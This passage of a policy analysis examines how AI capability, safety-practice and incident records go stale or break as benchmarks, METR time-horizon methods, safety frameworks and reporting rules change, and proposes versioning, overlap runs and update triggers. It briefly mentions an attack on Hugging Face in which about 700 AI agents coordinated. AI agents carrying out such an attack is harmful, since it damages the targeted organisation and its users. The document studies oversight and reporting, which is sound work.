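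But when disclosure is voluntary, a company that discloses information attracts more scrutiny than one that stays silent, as Arnold and Llerena observe. Requiring every developer to disclose would reduce that disadvantage, which may be one reason OpenAI now wants California to toughen SB 53 (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*).

The breach is also only weak evidence that companies will come forward when they aren't required to. Hugging Face had already gone public and told the police, and its investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server in their evidence, so OpenAI would probably have faced questions soon whatever it did. The German website is a better test of voluntary disclosure, and the public learned of that incident from journalists.

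## Keeping the records comparable as models and practices change

The Hugging Face record began to go out of date almost at once. OpenAI stopped using the research model within two weeks of the breach, changed its monitoring over the summer, and had released two newer Astra models by December. The record still describes July accurately, but a regulator who wants to know whether OpenAI has become safer since then has to compare that record with later ones that cover different models, tests and safeguards.

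Old data may describe systems much weaker than current ones. A series of figures can also break, meaning that the numbers change because the way of measuring them changed, even if the models and companies stayed the same.

### How fast capability data age

If a measure doubles every d months, a figure that is t months old is too low by a factor of

2^(t/d)

Most of the evidence about how quickly capabilities double comes from METR's time horizons. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) estimated in June that these horizons double roughly every four months. At that pace, the time horizon given in a report would be too low by a factor of about 1.7 after three months and 8 after a year.

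Other estimates of the doubling time d differ. METR's original paper, from March 2025, estimated about seven months. After enlarging its task suite in January, METR (2026) estimated 89 days for the period since 2024. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, gives 3.6 months based on a further METR update in November.

| Doubling time | Error after 3 months | After 6 months | After 12 months |
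|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.3 times | 1.8 times | 3.3 times |
| 4 months | 1.7 times | 2.8 times | 8 times |
| 3.6 months | 1.8 times | 3.2 times | 10 times |
| 89 days | 2.0 times | 4.1 times | 17 times |

Horizons grew faster than the formula would have predicted. In a January note on the limits of its method, METR (2026) says that they had grown about sixfold in the nine months since the original paper. The paper's seven-month doubling time would have predicted growth of only 2.4 times, and a four-month doubling time 4.8 times. A regulator who had corrected for age in early 2025 using the seven-month estimate, the best then available, would therefore have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 nine months later.

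Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, found that the leading model changed about every seven weeks. A quarterly report would miss one or two changes of leader, and a yearly report about seven. The model described in a report is therefore often no longer the one that people are most worried about. A change of leader may matter little by itself, though, since horizons that double every four months grow by only about a third in seven weeks.

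### Where the formula fails

Because a percentage score can't exceed 100%, a year of rapid progress can look like a small improvement on an easy test. Under the curve that METR uses for time horizons, the odds of success on a task (successes divided by failures) are (h/t)^β, where t is the length of the task and h is the horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. If β is 1, an eightfold rise in the horizon multiplies the odds by eight, which raises a score of 50% to 89% but a score of 90% only to 98.6%.

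The formula also needs a reliable starting value. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has warned since May 2026 that values above 16 hours are unreliable with the January suite. Claude Mythos Preview, which METR evaluated in March, had a horizon of at least 16 hours. Six months of doubling every four months would raise that to 45 hours. Faisal reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, can do tasks that take a person about a working week. This agreement is weaker evidence for the formula than it appears, because the 16 hours was a lower bound and METR had changed the tasks in the meantime.

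Progress can also come in jumps. *Think Fast*, a study of how well models do without writing out their reasoning, used data up to April 2026 to forecast time horizons for this kind of work. Its median forecast was that these could exceed 7 minutes by 2028, and it estimated 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* later put Astra's time horizon between 8 minutes and an hour, probably 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because Astra is close to the ceiling of that suite too, but even the low end exceeds the forecast for 2028.

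On real work, the four-month figure may exaggerate. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* gives OpenAI's estimates of how often agents completed its own research tasks without human intervention:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Fitting METR's curve to these figures, with each band's midpoint as the task length, gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. The horizon grew 2.6-fold in those seven months, compared with 3.4-fold if it had doubled every four months. The fitted 80% horizon rose only from about 13 minutes to 16, but these estimates are little more than guesses because each month has only two data points, both for much longer tasks. The small rise is consistent with Naam's argument in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the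 80% horizon on OpenAI's real tasks grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted.

OpenAI's figures reflect company practice as well as capability, because they depend partly on how readily its staff step in. They are still a good reason not to use one doubling time for everything. A report should state the doubling time (d) it uses, the tasks it comes from and the period it covers.

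The doubling time may be shrinking. METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic in autumn 2026 and found that the company's benchmark index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds METR's caveats, including that the earlier pace may have been unusually slow and that the index covers tasks that are easy to check. If a four-month doubling time fell to two months, a year-old report would be off by a factor of 64.

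### Breaks in capability series

#### Saturated tests

METR's January suite had 228 tasks, up from 170, and 31 of them would take a person at least eight hours. METR (2026) already called it "nearly saturated" in its February progress report. A suite can set an upper limit on a model's ability only if the model fails some of the tasks. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest ones, which left METR with an interval of 5 to 66 hours. At the four-month doubling pace, that spans about 15 months of progress, so METR could not tell from the result whether Opus 4.6 was ahead of the trend or behind it.

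To fix this, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks in its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Some of the new tasks measure something different from the old ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff considered none of them useful. In the same update, the leading models could do a week's worth of work on tasks with checkable answers. An average of the two results would mean very little, so a regulator should record results on tasks that require judgment as a separate series.

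#### Corrected tests

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems. The best score on its top tier was about 5% in July 2025 and 97.6% in September 2026, but the two scores come from different versions of the tier. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* replaced the original 50 problems with a corrected set of 43, as part of an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems.

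The correction can explain only a small part of the rise. Suppose the top tier had the same share of errors and every error made the test reject a right answer. A perfect model would then have scored 58% on the old version, and the 5% scored in July 2025 would be equivalent to about 9% on a corrected version, still far below 97.6%. The correction could have accounted for all of a smaller rise, such as from 50% to 60%.

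#### Retired tests

SWE-bench Verified was for a long time the standard test of whether models could fix faults in real software. In February 2026, OpenAI announced that the test was no longer a useful measure of coding ability. It had audited 138 problems that models often failed, which were 27.6% of the set, and found that at least 59.4% of them (about 16% of the whole test) had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions. Frontier models had also seen some of the problems in training. Faulty checks lower scores and exposure in training raises them, so no fixed adjustment can correct the old figures.

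When developers stop running a test, its series of results ends, and they choose what to report instead. thezvi, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, lists the benchmarks that OpenAI cited for its November models. Many of these benchmarks have version numbers, including the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines scores from several tests. In early September the leading models scored 53 on version 4.3 of the index, and in late November several were tied at 62 on version 5.0.1. Without the version numbers, a reader would take the nine-point difference as progress.

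#### Re-estimated values

METR has also changed its results without any change to the models or their test runs. Until 3 March 2026, its curve-fitting method included a penalty on steep slopes, which METR (2026) describes as a mistake. The penalty made every curve a little too flat. For the strongest models, a flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length, so METR overestimated their horizons. Removing the penalty cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and changed older ones less.

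A 20% cut equals about five or six weeks of progress at the four-month pace. Other choices matter more. Leaving out the publicly available tasks lowers METR's horizon for Opus 4.6 from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, or about three months of progress. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks, and METR suspects that the gap mostly reflects how much a handful of tasks can change the result.

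The curve can give a lower horizon for a better performance. When METR recalculated Opus 4.6's 50% horizon as if the model had never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes, the estimate dropped from 12 hours to 9. The few failures on easy tasks had flattened the curve, and removing them let it fall more steeply. A regulator comparing the two estimates could mistake the better performance for a decline in ability.

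### Evidence that arrives after its models are gone

Some of the most useful evidence takes the longest to collect. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices that tested whether AI models helped them with laboratory work. It found no significant difference in how many completed the whole series of tasks. The trial is far better evidence about real help than any written test, but it used models from mid-2025 and was published in February 2026. By then Anthropic had released Opus 4.6, whose software time horizon was about four times that of GPT-5, released in August 2025.

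Nobody knows how much of this improvement carries over to laboratory work, so the ageing formula can't convert the result. How well a finding applies to later models also depends on its direction. If the trial had found a large benefit, regulators could have assumed that later models help at least as much, unless their developers had added safeguards or removed knowledge. Regulators can't make a similar assumption from a finding of no clear benefit, because the next model might help.

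Repeating such a trial for every model would be too slow and expensive. A cheaper option is to pair it with a quick test, such as written questions about the same procedures, and run that test on the trial's models and every later one. If scores on the quick test rose sharply, a regulator would know that the trial needs repeating. This requires keeping the trial's models available to testers.

Even quick evaluations describe only part of what exists, and a public series that ends with the latest released model will tend to be months behind what the company is already using. METR published its Anthropic report a week after finishing the work, and based it partly on three unreleased models that had completed training between July and October. Infobae notes that METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed-up was higher than the company's own estimate of 1.7 times because METR included new, unreleased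 models.

### Breaks in the record of safety practices

Safety practices change irregularly, so no formula can bring an old record of them up to date. A record may stay accurate for a year and then become wrong in a day.

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, with a comprehensive rewrite. The old version contained a pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. If a regulator had recorded in January and again in March whether Anthropic was following its own framework, both entries might be "yes", even though the March framework was easier to comply with.

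A better record would store each commitment separately, with its exact wording and the dates it applied. After a rewrite, the company would mark each old commitment as kept, strengthened, weakened or dropped, and the regulator would check the labels. For a year afterward, auditors could also compare the company's conduct with both versions. This would show whether weaker promises had led to weaker practice. They may not have, since Anthropic still paused some training later that year.

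Safeguards often change without a new model. The classifier for test environments that Anthropic described in August applied to models it already had. A company could also loosen a filter because customers had complained about refusals. A record organised by model would not capture either change. Each version of a safeguard therefore needs recorded start and end times, so that an investigator can look up what was in force when an incident happened.

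An increase in safety work can also be mistaken for an increase in safety. TechRadar reports that documented contributions to safety and alignment at OpenAI rose 77% between January and September 2026. OpenAI attributes this to recruitment and to staff moving into safety work, which is good if the work is useful. But coding agents improved over the same months, so each contribution may have taken less effort. The share of staff time and computing power that goes to safety would be easier to compare across years than the number of contributions.

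### Why incident counts rise

Reported incidents can triple even if models behave as they did before. Suppose companies report 40 incidents one year and 120 the next, while use of their models doubles and the share of incidents they detect rises from 40% to 60%. Actual incidents then rose from 100 to 200, in line with use, so the rate per run didn't change. To calculate that rate, the regulator needs the number of runs in each year and the share of incidents companies detect, measured with test incidents staged the same way in both years.

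Changing who may report has a similar effect. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) cites a study of generative-AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. If a regulator had counted only the monitors' alerts and then added reports from people, the total would have risen by 62% with no extra incidents.

Categories also become outdated. Sidhu and colleagues observe that if incidents were sorted using a list of AI methods drawn up before the transformer, the design behind current language models, most would now fall under "other". Revising the list too often makes it impossible to compare data from different years. They see less of a problem with using several classifications side by side, as the AI Incident Database does, because one may sort events by cause and another by harm. But nobody has applied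 any of that database's classifications to all its entries.

California's first yearly summary of critical safety incidents is due after 1 January 2027, and several groups want the state to widen the definition. If the Legislature does so in the second or third year, the count will probably jump and be hard to compare with earlier years. The state could reduce this problem by collecting voluntary reports of the wider set of events from the start and publishing the two totals separately.

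### Remedies and their costs

#### Version numbers

Every model, test, harness, safeguard and framework in a report should have a version number. METR's tracker is a good example, since it keeps the old and new suites as separate series and has a dated log of additions and corrections. Developers also need a rule for numbering changes. A workable one is to issue a new main version whenever old and new results are no longer comparable, and a minor version for any other change. Without such a rule, a company could blame every bad result on the previous version.

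#### Overlap runs

When a test changes, evaluators should run some of the same models on both versions. METR did this with its January suite. Two versions of GPT-4 had time horizons 35% and 57% lower on the new suite, while GPT-5's was 55% higher. The doubling time for horizons since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. A regulator who had checked only GPT-5 might have raised all the old values by 55%, which would have moved GPT-4's in the wrong direction. The models run on both versions therefore have to include weak, middling and strong ones.

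Evaluators have little time to rerun older models. METR says one evaluation involves about 1,000 runs and typically takes at least one or two weeks. Its August list of models without a time horizon included Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. At that rate, rerunning five older models one after another would take five to ten weeks. Developers would also have to keep old checkpoints available and secure. The burden would be smaller if all evaluators agreed to use the same few reference models.

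Overlapping old and new reporting also works for company data. If California had self-driving companies file both disengagement reports and the new system-failure reports for one year, analysts could estimate how the old figures relate to the new ones.

#### Retained raw data

METR could correct its mistake for the whole series because it still had the result of every attempt. It publishes the data and the analysis code, so outsiders can try other methods, and at least one has fitted a different curve. Its report on Anthropic is much harder to check. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, saying it was proprietary and could help competitors. If METR later finds an error in that report, the public won't be able to check the new figure.

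Where raw data is too sensitive to publish, the regulator or an outside evaluator could hold it under seal, with permission to reanalyse it. Storing it costs money and gives thieves another target, so it makes sense to keep the result of every attempt for a long time, but full transcripts only for tests that support an important decision.

#### A stable core and a changeable annex

A form can have a core that stays the same for years and an annex that the regulator revises, perhaps once a year.

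| Record | Core | Annex |
|---|---|---|
| System | Checkpoint, test dates, tester, number of runs, known faults | Which tests to run, harnesses, computing budgets |
| Safety practice | Safeguard versions and dates, share of activity monitored, time from alert to review | Types of staged incident, current threats |
| Incident | Dates, description, number of events, runs behind them | Categories of cause and harm |

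Items would leave the annex only after companies had reported the old and new items together for one year. This would require a permanent staff who know enough to revise the annex, and companies would duplicate some work during the overlap.

### When to update a report

The ageing formula can help set a deadline. To keep the error below a factor of f, a company has to replace a report within d × log₂(f) months, where d is the doubling time in months. With a four-month doubling time, that is four months for a factor of 2 and about ten weeks for a factor of 1.5. But a deadline isn't enough by itself, because a company could deploy a much stronger model the day after filing.

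The EU code combines dates with events. The AI Office receives an updated Model Report when a company has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the model's risks no longer holds. The code's examples of such grounds are:

- a condition that the company itself had named as undermining its case comes about
- the model's capabilities, propensities or access to tools change materially, for instance through further training or a larger computing budget
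- people use the model, or build it into products, in a materially different way
- a serious incident or near miss involves this model or a similar one
- new developments cast doubt on the earlier tests or offer much better ones

A company that deliberately changes a model on the market must finish updating the model's report before releasing the change. For its most capable models, it must also update the report at least every six months, unless the model has not changed, a more capable one is due in less than a month, or the model counts as similarly safe to one already assessed. The company must assess its framework every 12 months, or sooner if it has reason to think the framework is no longer adequate or that it is failing to follow the framework. Updates to either document need a version number, a date and an explanation of what changed.

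These triggers cover most of the breaks described above. For example, the audit of SWE-bench Verified would be a reason to revisit any risk assessment that relied on that benchmark. But the word "materially" leaves the company to make the first judgment about whether a change counts, and ten small changes might each seem immaterial but add up to a different model. Adding a numerical threshold would help, such as requiring an update whenever a score on a fixed set of tests has moved by more than an agreed amount since the last report. The six-month limit is also loose, since horizons would grow by a factor of 2.8 in that time if they doubled every four months.

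### Fixed or adaptable formats

A fixed format lets readers compare companies and stops each company from choosing the measure that flatters it. Naam complains that he can't compare Anthropic with OpenAI because Anthropic has not released equally detailed data on how well its agents do real work. A legal duty to report the same few figures would solve that, but it could also make a bad measure permanent. California collected disengagement figures from 2014 until 2026, although companies and outside experts had criticised them for years.

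SB 53 instead lets each company design its own framework. Singer and colleagues defend this approach partly because the companies hold much of the expertise. They also expect California's early choices, such as how detailed the frameworks should be, to shape its approach for years. An adaptable system can therefore become fixed by habit, with each company using a different format.

A fixed format makes the most sense for plain facts such as dates, versions and amounts of use, which stay meaningful after a test falls out of use, and the least sense for the tests themselves. Companies should be free to add measures, but the regulator should decide when to drop one, because a company has a motive to drop a measure on which its results are getting worse.

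Even a simple count may change meaning as AI systems change. The number of runs is the natural denominator for incidents today, when a run usually means one agent working on one task. But about 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, sharing files and dividing up the work, and it is unclear whether a regulator should count that as 700 runs or one. Recording agent-hours and computing power alongside the number of runs would let later analysts convert between measures if the run stops being a useful unit.
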